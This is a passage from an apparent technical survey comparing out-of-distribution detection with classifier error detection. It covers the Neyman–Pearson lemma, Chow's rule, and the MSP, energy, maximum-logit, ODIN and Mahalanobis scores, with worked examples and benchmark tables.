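The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that no rule catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate than a threshold on the density ratio. Because this holds at every threshold, the density ratio also has the highest possible AUROC for OOD detection. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) applies the lemma to OOD detection, but notes that the OOD density is unknown in practice, so nobody can compute the ratio without a further assumption.

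The same lemma also works for errors, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains. The two densities are then those of the correct and the wrong predictions. For a classifier with accuracy a, they are

p(x | correct) = p_in(x) × (1 − e(x)) / a

p(x | wrong) = p_in(x) × e(x) / (1 − a)

Dividing one by the other gives

(1 − e(x)) / e(x) × (1 − a) / a

The ID density cancels, so e(x) is the only part of the ratio that varies from input to input. The ratio falls as e(x) rises, so the lemma gives the same ranking as Chow's. Two inputs with the same error probability should therefore rank equally for error detection, however common each one is.

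The density ratio for OOD detection contains no class probabilities. Relabeling images of dog and cat breeds as just "dog" and "cat" makes many images of similar breeds easy to classify, which changes the best ranking for errors. The densities of the images stay the same, so the best ranking for separating them from a given set of OOD inputs does too.

### A one-dimensional example

In a simple example, each input is a single number x from one of two equally common classes. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −2 and class B one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The best classifier predicts A for negative numbers and B for positive ones, and it gets 2.3% of these inputs wrong. OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between −8 and 8, so their density in that range is 0.0625.

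| x | ID density | Density ratio | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 1.97 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 3.19 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.43 | 0.0000001 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.035 | 0.000000002 |

Chow's rule and the density ratio rank x = 0 and x = 5 in opposite orders. At 0, both classes are equally likely, so the prediction is wrong half the time, and Chow's rule rejects 0 before any other input. At 5, the chance of an error is about 2 in a billion, so Chow's rule keeps it. But ID inputs are fairly common near 0, and their density is about 24 times lower at 5, so the density ratio ranks 5 as much more likely to be OOD than 0.

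If a system ranks ID inputs by density ratio and rejects the lowest 5.3%, it rejects only inputs more than 3.6 away from zero, where the classifier is almost never wrong. The error rate among the remaining predictions rises slightly, from 2.3% to 2.4%, because nearly all the rejected predictions were correct. If the system instead ranks by Chow's rule and rejects the same share, it rejects the inputs between about −0.45 and 0.45, and the error rate falls to 0.8%.

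The AUROCs for the whole example are as follows:

| Ranking | Correct predictions against errors | ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest true class probability | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Density ratio | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The density ratio still detects errors fairly well because the ID density also dips between the two classes, where the errors are. The class probability is much worse than guessing at OOD detection because most of the OOD inputs lie far outside both classes, where one class is far more likely than the other. MSP did better on real images, with an AUROC above 0.7 for most of the new classes in the benchmarks.

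### When the two rankings agree

The disagreement in the example depends on where the OOD inputs lie. If they instead followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, most would fall between the two classes. The density ratio would then be lowest at 0 and increase with distance from 0, as the largest class probability does. The two rules would rank all inputs identically, so one score would be optimal for both tasks.

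In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the two rejection rules on an example with two normal classes. Chow's rule rejects only the region between the classes. The density-ratio rule also rejects the regions on their outer sides, where the classifier is confident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MSP is a strong baseline for both tasks because both rules reject the middle region, and that it misses some OOD inputs because only the density-ratio rule rejects the outer regions. Their illustration assumes that OOD inputs lie far from the centers of the known classes.

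OOD inputs can also lie at the center of a class. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, construct a one-dimensional case with three classes centered at −1, 1 and 3. The OOD inputs cluster tightly around 3, the center of the largest class, where the classifier is fairly confident. Because the distributions are known, both ideal rankings can be computed and compared. For OOD detection, the density ratio had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the ideal error score. On OSCR, which measures how accurate the predictions on the kept ID inputs are, the ideal error score was higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.82. Franc and colleagues conclude that the best method for separating ID from OOD inputs can be the worst at detecting errors, and vice versa.

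The two rankings can also agree because a real classifier has to estimate the class probabilities from examples. Its estimates are likely to be worse where examples are sparse, so some errors will concentrate there even if the classes are easy to tell apart in principle. An input's familiarity then helps predict whether the classifier will get it wrong. This may be one reason novelty scores still ranked errors much better than chance in most of the benchmarks, although a dip in density between classes would have the same effect.

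Sparse training data and errors don't always occur together. In FD-Shifts, a classifier that sorted CIFAR-100 images into groups of classes was right on most images from classes missing from its training data. If a shift changes only how often each kind of input occurs, and not how likely each label is for a given input, Chow's ranking is still the best one for errors, although the density ratio changes.

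### How ID errors affect an OOD score's AUROC

The usual OOD test also rewards a score for not detecting errors, because it counts misclassified in-distribution inputs as inputs to keep. Jaeger and colleagues object to this.

The size of the reward follows from the definition of AUROC as the probability that a random ID input outranks a random OOD input. The ID input is a correct prediction with probability a and an error with probability 1 − a, so

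OOD AUROC = a × AUROC(correct against OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(errors against OOD)

Suppose a classifier gets 25% of its ID inputs wrong, and a score has an AUROC of 0.85 for correct predictions against OOD inputs and 0.40 for errors against OOD inputs. Its OOD AUROC is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.738. If a new score raises the value for errors to 0.60 and leaves the value for correct predictions at 0.85, the OOD AUROC rises to 0.788. A paper could report a five-point improvement, although correct predictions are no better separated from OOD inputs than before.

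A higher rank for errors does not always damage error detection. Consider three correct predictions with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, one error at 0.4, and two OOD inputs at 0.7 and 0.5:

| Score of the error | OOD AUROC | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.67 |

At 0.55, the error outranks one OOD input but ranks below every correct prediction, so OOD detection improves without making error detection worse. At 0.75, it outranks both OOD inputs but also one correct prediction, which makes error detection worse. If all OOD inputs ranked below all errors, and all errors below all correct predictions, a single score would be perfect for both tasks. The tasks conflict because the groups overlap, so raising errors above OOD inputs tends to raise them above some correct predictions too.

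The incentive to rank errors as more in-distribution than OOD inputs is weak for accurate classifiers. With an error rate of 2%, even raising the AUROC of errors against OOD inputs from 0 to 1 would add only 0.02 to the overall OOD detection AUROC. The incentive matters more on hard data sets such as CIFAR-40, and may be one reason why ODIN, which Kim and colleagues had tuned on outliers, ranked errors worse than MSP there.

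Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured the two parts of the OOD AUROC separately in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained 396 image classifiers of three network types on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs from shopping websites. Most classifiers were trained with some wrong labels, up to 40%, but the test labels were clean. They applied 20 post hoc scores to each classifier and took the median result for each score over seven OOD data sets, including house numbers, textures, satellite images and food.

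MSP had a median AUROC of about 0.5 for distinguishing the classifier's errors from OOD inputs, so it tended to give the errors no more confidence than it gave the OOD inputs. Only four of the 20 scores had a median of at least 0.6, and all four use the network's internal features rather than only its outputs. None of the other medians exceeded 0.55.

An AUROC of 0.5 between ID errors and OOD inputs is acceptable if the goal is to stop wrong answers. The classifier is wrong on its ID errors and on inputs from new classes, so both should rank low, and their order relative to each other does not matter. This AUROC counts against MSP only if the system must keep ID errors while rejecting OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat the weak separation as an important limitation of OOD detectors, but they also ask whether anyone wants a detector to ignore ID mistakes.

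Their results also help explain why more accurate classifiers often appear better at OOD detection. Accuracy correlated with OOD AUROC most strongly for MSP, but it had little or no correlation with how well a score separated errors from OOD inputs. If the two components stay at the earlier values of 0.85 and 0.40, raising accuracy from 75% to 95% lifts the OOD AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83, because the classifier makes fewer of the mistakes that lower it.

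Humblot-Renaux and colleagues repeated the test in a more realistic setting, using networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify bird species or aircraft models. The OOD images showed species and aircraft models left out of training. All 20 scores again separated errors from OOD images poorly, and adding wrong labels to the training data made the separation worse.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

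*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class an input belongs to, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Scores such as MSP measure label uncertainty, which can be high for an ID image and low for an image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes.

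Li and colleagues' evidence for hard in-distribution (ID) images comes from ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from more than one class. They used human annotations to find these images and tested five networks, from a small ResNet-18 to a very large vision transformer. The networks were more uncertain about the multi-label images than about other ID images. When the multi-label images were the only ID inputs, scores based on the networks' outputs distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training set, with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

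Some photographs show more than one object, such as a desk and a keyboard, when the test accepts only one of them as the answer. Low confidence on such an image is usually reasonable for error detection, because the prediction has a real chance of being counted as wrong. In an OOD test, the same low confidence is a mistake, because the image comes from the training distribution.

The opposite problem appeared with striped textures. The networks' predictions were about as confident on these as on ordinary ID images, and all the output-based scores that Li and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. Thresholds set to keep 95% of ID images let through, on average, more than 60% of OOD images, whether the score was MSP, maximum logit, energy or entropy.

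A confident prediction on OOD data can be correct. In one language experiment, Li and colleagues used a model trained on the MultiNLI data set to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used SNLI as OOD data, and more than 95% of its examples passed as ID. But SNLI has the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and the model may have classified many of those examples correctly.

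The softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so its probabilities may contain no information about whether an input belongs to a new class. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where all known classes are equally likely at every point. With ten known classes, the largest probability is then always 0.1, both where a new class never occurs and where nearly every input belongs to it. The paper also shows that Chow's rule and the density-ratio rule are special cases of one optimal rule for systems that must reject both errors and OOD inputs.

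Even a perfect model of the ID density may not give the best ranking for OOD detection because, as Li and colleagues point out, the density is only half of the ratio. In their example, ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, respectively, and a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ID density assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking by the density ratio, which falls as x increases, gives 0.92. A wrong model that places the center of the ID data far to the left would produce the same order as the ratio, and so would detect OOD inputs better than the correct model.

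The ID density also depends on the scale used to measure the input. For instance, replacing each number with its logarithm can change which of two inputs has the higher density. The ratio between the ID and OOD densities at each input stays the same, because the conversion multiplies both by the same factor.

Another possible remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from too little training data. Li and colleagues argue that this cannot be the same as OOD uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty disappears as the training set grows, while OOD inputs remain possible. They tested this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer kept a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As they added training data, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

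Li and colleagues call OOD detection with ordinary classifiers "fundamentally flawed", which is a stronger conclusion than their results support. They acknowledge that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their examples do show that a classifier's confidence in a label cannot reliably indicate whether an input is familiar.

### How far the argument supports MSP

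Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true class probabilities, but a softmax output only estimates them. The estimate should be useful because classifiers usually train on the log-loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. However, a network with limited data and flexibility will not reach that minimum everywhere, and it may not always choose the most likely class. For a given network, the best score for detecting errors is the true probability that its prediction is right. MSP gives the best ranking only if it puts inputs in the same order as this probability.

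Calibration is separate from ranking. Probabilities that are far too high can still rank predictions well, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier showed, and Zhu and colleagues found that better calibration need not improve the ranking. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies easily. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15.0 to 5.7 percentage points, but the AUROC of MSP for detecting errors barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.846.

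Training can also worsen the ranking. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full confidence. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC of MSP for errors from 0.90 to 0.81 with the same type of network, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Results were similar with two other network types, but on CIFAR-100 the AUROC fell by at most 0.025. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such methods erase information about how hard each example is. The score was MSP throughout, so how well it detects errors depends on the classifier's training as well as on Chow's rule.

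MSP can also rank predictions in the wrong order when its bias differs between classes. A network might be right on 70% of its "cat" predictions with an MSP of 0.9 and on 85% of its "dog" predictions with an MSP of 0.8. MSP would then rank the cat predictions higher, although they are less reliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In this example, a lower threshold for dogs than for cats would keep the dog predictions and reject the less reliable cat predictions.

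Under this theory, other error scores could therefore beat MSP by estimating the probability of a correct prediction more accurately, as ConfidNet apparently did on familiar CAMELYON images.

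## Energy, maximum logit and ODIN scores

The energy score, maximum logit and ODIN start from the same logits as MSP. MSP depends only on how far the largest logit lies above the others. Energy and maximum logit also depend on the overall size of the logits, which makes them better at detecting OOD inputs but worse at separating errors from correct predictions. ODIN's high softmax temperature and small change to the input have a similar effect.

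### How MSP relates to energy and maximum logit

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the predicted class gives

log MSP = largest logit − log(sum of the exponentials of all logits)

The largest logit is the maximum logit score, and the logarithm on the right is the energy score, so log MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the energy score, derives this identity. The paper defines energy with the opposite sign, so familiar inputs have low energy, and uses negative energy as the score.

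Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck gives image A the logits 6, 5 and −11, and image B the logits 4, −2 and −2. It predicts "cat" for both.

| Score | Image A | Image B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.731 | 0.995 | B |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 4 | A |
| Energy | 6.31 | 4.00 | A |

If the probabilities were calibrated, the prediction would be wrong 27% of the time for images like A and 0.5% of the time for images like B. A system that can send only one of them to a person for review should therefore send A, but it would send B if it used energy or maximum logit as its score.

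Adding the same number to every logit changes energy and maximum logit, but not MSP, the predicted class or its margin over the other classes. For example, subtracting 3 from each of A's logits gives 3, 2 and −14. The MSP is still 0.731, but maximum logit and energy now rank A below B.

Energy also gives a higher score to a prediction with a close competitor. Rearranging the identity gives energy = maximum logit − log MSP, and the last term adds more when the prediction is less certain. An image C with the logits 6, −3 and −3 has the same maximum logit as A and an MSP of 0.9998, but its energy is 6.00, compared with 6.31 for A. Among images with the same maximum logit, energy ranks them in the reverse order of MSP. Energy can exceed maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 4.6 for a hundred. The two scores should therefore behave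 similarly, with energy somewhat worse at detecting errors.

### Why the size of the logits helps with OOD inputs

A network can be nearly certain about an OOD image even when the logits are smaller than usual. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an MSP of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Familiar images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score. The log of MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score, so much of the difference between familiar and OOD images cancels out.

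Training may explain the larger logits. The log-loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Liu and colleagues argue that this also raises the energy score of ID images, because the correct class usually dominates the sum of exponentials. They also describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, but the log-loss does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested. The loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a network could add 10 to every logit of one image, raising the image's energy score by 10 without affecting the loss.

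In tests on six OOD data sets, energy usually detected OOD images better than MSP, though the improvement was larger at one threshold than across the whole ranking. At a threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 51% with MSP to 33% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on textures (from 0.885 to 0.852) and house numbers (from 0.919 to 0.910). For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose more, from 0.755 to 0.796.

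Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed maximum logit for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes. Many classes look alike, so the softmax often splits its probability among several. Even an ID image may then get a low MSP, they write, "because the object's exact class is difficult to determine". Maximum logit avoids this problem because logits don't have to sum to 1.

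Image A has high logits for both "cat" and "dog", which suggests that it shows a familiar kind of animal that the classifier may well misname. Its low MSP is therefore misleading for OOD detection but useful for error detection, as with the ImageNet photographs that show several objects.

The gains that Hendrycks and colleagues measured fit their explanation. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.902 for OOD detection, against 0.901 for MSP. For a network trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the average was 0.86 with maximum logit and 0.76 with MSP. Much of that gain came from artificial blob images (0.72 to 0.98) and textures (0.65 to 0.79). The AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64 on photographs of other kinds of scene, which were the closest in this test to new classes that resemble the training classes.

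### ODIN's temperature

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN as a modification of MSP. Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 moves the class probabilities closer together. The predicted class stays the same, but two images can change places in the ranking:

| Temperature | MSP of image A | MSP of image B |
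|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.479 | 0.477 |
| 1,000 | 0.3353 | 0.3347 |

The order flips at a temperature of about 9.6. For high temperatures, Liang and colleagues approximate the softmax with a Taylor expansion. With N classes, its leading terms are

MSP at temperature T ≈ (1 / N) × (1 + (largest logit − mean logit) / T)

At a very high temperature, the score therefore ranks images by the largest logit minus the mean logit. For A and B the mean is 0, so the values are 6 and 4, and A ranks higher. Image C, with the logits 6, −3 and −3, also gets 6. In this limit A and C tie, although A's second-largest logit is close to its largest and C's is not.

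The next term in the expansion contains the squares of the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others. For a given average gap, uneven gaps lower the score. A's gaps are 1 and 17, while B's are both 6. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have more uneven gaps than OOD images with the same average. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a photograph of a dog similar logits for "dog" and "cat", and much lower logits for "car" and "truck". For an OOD image, one logit was large and the rest were close together.

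A high temperature makes this term negligible, so the dog photograph's resemblance to a cat no longer lowers its score. That helps OOD detection, since the photograph comes from the training distribution. But error detection gets worse, because the small gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits is also the best sign in the logits that the network may have misclassified the photograph.

Liang and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and chose 1,000 for most combinations of network and data, though raising the temperature above about 100 made little difference. With a temperature near 1, the score depends more on the gap between the top class and the runner-up, and a well-chosen temperature can make MSP slightly better at catching errors.

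### ODIN's input perturbation

ODIN also changes the image before scoring it. It computes the gradient of the log of the score with respect to every pixel, which shows whether a higher pixel value would raise or lower the score. It then shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the score, and runs the network again on the changed image. The predicted class still comes from the original. For small ε, the effect is approximately

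log score after = log score before + ε × (sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels)

The perturbation adds a measure of how sensitive the score is to small changes in the image. Liang and colleagues found that this sensitivity tended to be greater for ID images than for OOD images with the same score, so the perturbation raises the scores of ID images more.

ODIN's ε, the size of its input perturbation, was tuned only to separate in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, without regard to the classifier's errors. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original search covered 21 values on a validation set that was half ID and half OOD, and was repeated for each OOD data set.

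At a temperature of 1, the perturbation tends to raise the scores of doubtful predictions most. The gradient of log MSP is the sum of the gradients of the logit gaps between the predicted class and each other class, each weighted by the other class's probability. These weights sum to 1 − MSP, which is 0.27 for A and 0.005 for B. If small changes to the pixels affect the logit gaps about equally in both images, A's log score rises more than 50 times as much as B's. This narrows the difference in scores that an engineer would need to tell the doubtful prediction from the safe one.

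At a temperature of 1,000, all classes have nearly the same weight, so the perturbation no longer favors doubtful predictions in this way. The increase in the score depends instead on how sensitive the gap between the largest logit and the mean logit is to changes in the input. High sensitivity does not mean the prediction is right, so the perturbation can reorder predictions for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

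### Why the scores agree with two classes

With only two classes, MSP, maximum logit and energy normally give the same ranking, because the gradients of the log-loss with respect to the logits always add up to zero. Each gradient is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the gradients are −0.2 and 0.2.

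Each training step therefore changes the last-layer weights of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, and the sum of the two sets of weights stays at its small starting value. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, brings the sum even closer to zero. The two logits end up nearly opposite, such as 3 and −3. If they are z and −z, with z positive, the scores are

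maximum logit = z

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−2z))

energy = z + log(1 + exp(−2z))

All three increase with z, so they rank inputs in the same order. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change that order either, so the perturbation is the only part of ODIN that can.

Maximum logit and MSP tie on CAMELYON in FD-Shifts, which fits this explanation because that data set has only two classes, tissue with and without a tumor. The small difference between the two scores on images from new sites may come from differently trained classifiers, since Jaeger and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each score.

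With three or more classes, the gradients still add up to zero, so the logits of each input tend to have nearly the same sum. But inputs with the same sum can have different gaps between their logits. The logits of A and B both add up to zero, for example, and the scores still rank them differently. Because the sum is nearly constant, so is the mean, and ranking by the largest logit minus the mean, as ODIN does at high temperatures, is almost the same as ranking by maximum logit.

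The constant mean may also explain why a high temperature does not improve the energy score. When Liu and colleagues raised the temperature in the energy formula to as much as 1,000, OOD detection got worse. At such temperatures, the score approaches the mean logit plus a constant, so it varies little between inputs.

### Errors on CIFAR and ImageNet

ODIN scores still contain a good deal of information about errors. Liang and colleagues used a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, and set a threshold that kept 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The network classified up to 98.5% of the kept images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones. Its overall error rate was 4.8%, so rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth removed about three quarters of the errors. We can't tell from these figures whether MSP would have removed more.

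Zhu and colleagues compared the scores directly on ID errors. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeated each training run three times, and computed every score from the same trained networks. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was as follows:

| Data | Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
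| | WideResNet | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.747 |
| | DenseNet | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.849 | 0.777 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| | WideResNet | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.810 |
| | DenseNet | 0.862 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 0.757 |

The order is the same in every row and under AURC. Energy is always slightly worse than maximum logit, as the identity suggests, although some of the differences are too small to matter. ReAct also did worse than MSP in all six cases, by 1 to 18 points.

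On CIFAR-10, MSP outperformed energy by 0.027 to 0.054 for these fully trained networks, compared with 0.089 for the frozen networks of Kalita and Singh. Full training seems to reduce MSP's advantage without removing it.

The differences matter at a practical threshold. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions would have let through 63% of the errors even with MSP, compared with 71% for maximum logit, 74% for energy and 76% for ODIN.

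ODIN's losses are larger than its temperature alone would explain. Without its input perturbation, ODIN at a high temperature should rank inputs in nearly the same order as maximum logit. But on CIFAR-10, the WideResNet had an AUROC of 0.906 with maximum logit and 0.747 with ODIN. The perturbation probably explains this gap. This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, who found ODIN clearly worse than MSP only on the benchmark where they used a perturbation. Their two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the perturbation's effect.

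Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the full ImageNet data set, which has 1,000 classes, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks that classified 70% and 76% of the images correctly. The OOD scores again detected errors less well than MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend maximum logit for OOD detection on large data sets with many similar classes, such as ImageNet, but this advice does not apply to detecting errors.

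### Errors of video classifiers

Most of these comparisons use photographs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested the scores on classifiers that recognize human actions from several kinds of input at once. These are video, sound and optical flow, which records how parts of the picture move from frame to frame. A separate network processes each kind of input, and a final classifier combines their features. The paper mainly proposes a new training method, but it also reports MSP, maximum logit and energy for ordinarily trained classifiers. The AUROC for errors on familiar data was as follows:

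| Data set | Inputs | Accuracy | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | video, flow | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| Kinetics-600 | video, flow | 81.2% | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | video, flow | 74.3% | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| HAC | video, flow | 82.1% | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| HAC | video, sound | 88.1% | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| HAC | flow, sound | 68.4% | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
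| HAC | all three | 87.2% | 0.914 | 0.878 | 0.870 |

MSP scored higher than both maximum logit and energy in five of the seven rows, leading maximum logit by about 2 to 6 points. In the other two rows, both scores were slightly better than MSP on EPIC-Kitchens, and only maximum logit was slightly better on HAC with flow and sound. Energy scored below maximum logit in all seven rows.

Both exceptions involve the least accurate classifiers in the table. Their softmax probabilities may be poor estimates of the true probabilities, in which case comparing the classes would help less. But the leads over MSP are at most 0.6 points and the test sets are small, so the leads could easily disappear with another set of clips. The percentages published for HAC are consistent with a test set of 218 clips, of which the classifier with flow and sound got 69 wrong.

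In the same paper, Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested OOD detection with HMDB51 as the familiar data, and there maximum logit and energy did better than MSP. Averaged over four OOD data sets, the AUROC was 0.926 for both, compared with 0.901 for MSP. In detecting the classifier's errors on HMDB51, MSP had scored 0.026 higher than maximum logit and 0.033 higher than energy. The two tests may have used different trained classifiers, because the researchers report an accuracy of 87.2% for the OOD test and 86.2% for the error test.

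## Mahalanobis and other feature-space scores

The features of an input are the numbers in the network's last internal layer, from which the final layer computes the logits. A ResNet-34, a medium-sized convolutional network, has 512 of them. Feature-space scores compare an input's features with those of the training images and flag the input if its features are unusual. This can catch OOD inputs whose logits look normal. But these scores can also flag an image that clearly belongs to one class, because its features are unusual, and miss one that lies halfway between two classes but has fairly ordinary features.

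The final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features, so much of the information in the features never reaches the logits. MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, and ten classes give nine independent gaps, so the 512 features can change in at least 503 independent directions without changing MSP. If an OOD image differs from the training images mainly in those directions, a feature score can detect it even when MSP can't.

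### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary. The computation has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class. This gives one mean, μ, per class.
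2. Subtract the class mean from each image's features, and compute a single covariance matrix, Σ, from the differences of all classes together. It records how much the features vary within a class and which of them vary together.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared distance to every class mean, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Take the smallest of these distances. Its negative is the score, so familiar inputs score higher.

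The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot. If the features' standard deviation in some direction is 3, a deviation of 6 adds (6/3)² = 4 to the squared distance.

The shared covariance matrix connects the score to the softmax. If the features of every class follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax over logits linear in the features. Lee and colleagues therefore expect a trained softmax classifier to have roughly normal features, although a softmax over linear logits doesn't imply them. In their tests, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax prediction.

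The full method adds two refinements. Like ODIN, it shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. It also computes Mahalanobis scores at several layers and sums them using weights that Lee and colleagues fitted to separate ID from OOD validation images. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.899 for MSP and 0.939 for the plain Mahalanobis score. Adding the pixel shift raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.983, and using both refinements raised it to 0.991.

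Neither refinement takes the classifier's errors into account. Early layers respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges and textures, so giving them weight probably makes the score depend even less on how the classes compare.

### An example with two class means

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes. Class A has its mean at (−2, 0) and class B at (2, 0). The covariance matrix is the identity, so Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance.

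| Features | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0) | 36 | 4 | 0.0000001 |
| (2, 4) | 32 | 16 | 0.0003 |

A system that flags inputs with a squared distance above 6 keeps about 95% of ID inputs. It accepts the input (0, 0), where the prediction is wrong half the time, but flags (2, 4), where the prediction is wrong about once in 3,000 cases.

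Distance changes with movement in every direction, including directions that don't affect the choice of class. Moving from (2, 0) to (2, 4) adds 16 to the squared distance from both means, so the odds between A and B stay the same, but the score falls from 0 to −16.

The distance to the nearest mean also does not show how close the other mean is. The points (0, 0) and (4, 0) get the same score because each has a squared distance of 4 from its nearest mean, but an error is more than four million times as likely at (0, 0) as at (4, 0).

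The two distances together contain the missing information. For equally common classes,

log odds of the nearest class = ½ × (squared distance to the other mean − squared distance to the nearest mean)

For (2, 4) the log-odds are ½ × (32 − 16) = 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. For (0, 0) they are 0, or even odds. With more than two classes, applying softmax to minus half of each squared distance gives the class probabilities. The features therefore contain the information needed to detect errors, but the Mahalanobis score discards it by keeping only the smallest distance.

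Under the same assumptions, the score can be split into two parts:

−½ × (nearest squared distance) = log(largest class probability) + log(density of the features) + constant

The best ranking for errors uses only the probability of the predicted class. Adding the logarithm of that probability to the log density lowers the total by at most 0.7 with two classes and 4.6 with a hundred. The log density can vary far more. With 512 normally distributed features, ordinary variation alone gives half the squared Mahalanobis distance between an image and its own class mean a standard deviation of 16, which can easily outweigh the effect of any doubt about the class.

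Adding irrelevant features to the example shows how quickly this happens. If the network had only the first feature, the nearest distance would detect errors with an AUROC of about 0.90. Adding the second feature lowers the AUROC to about 0.8. With 100 irrelevant features it is 0.54, and with 1,000 it is 0.51, barely better than guessing. Ranking by the largest class probability gives 0.96 in every case.

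Real networks do better than this, as the FD-Shifts results for CIFAR-100 showed. Misclassified images may tend to be unusual in many directions, not only in those that separate the classes, in which case the extra features would contain some information about errors.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

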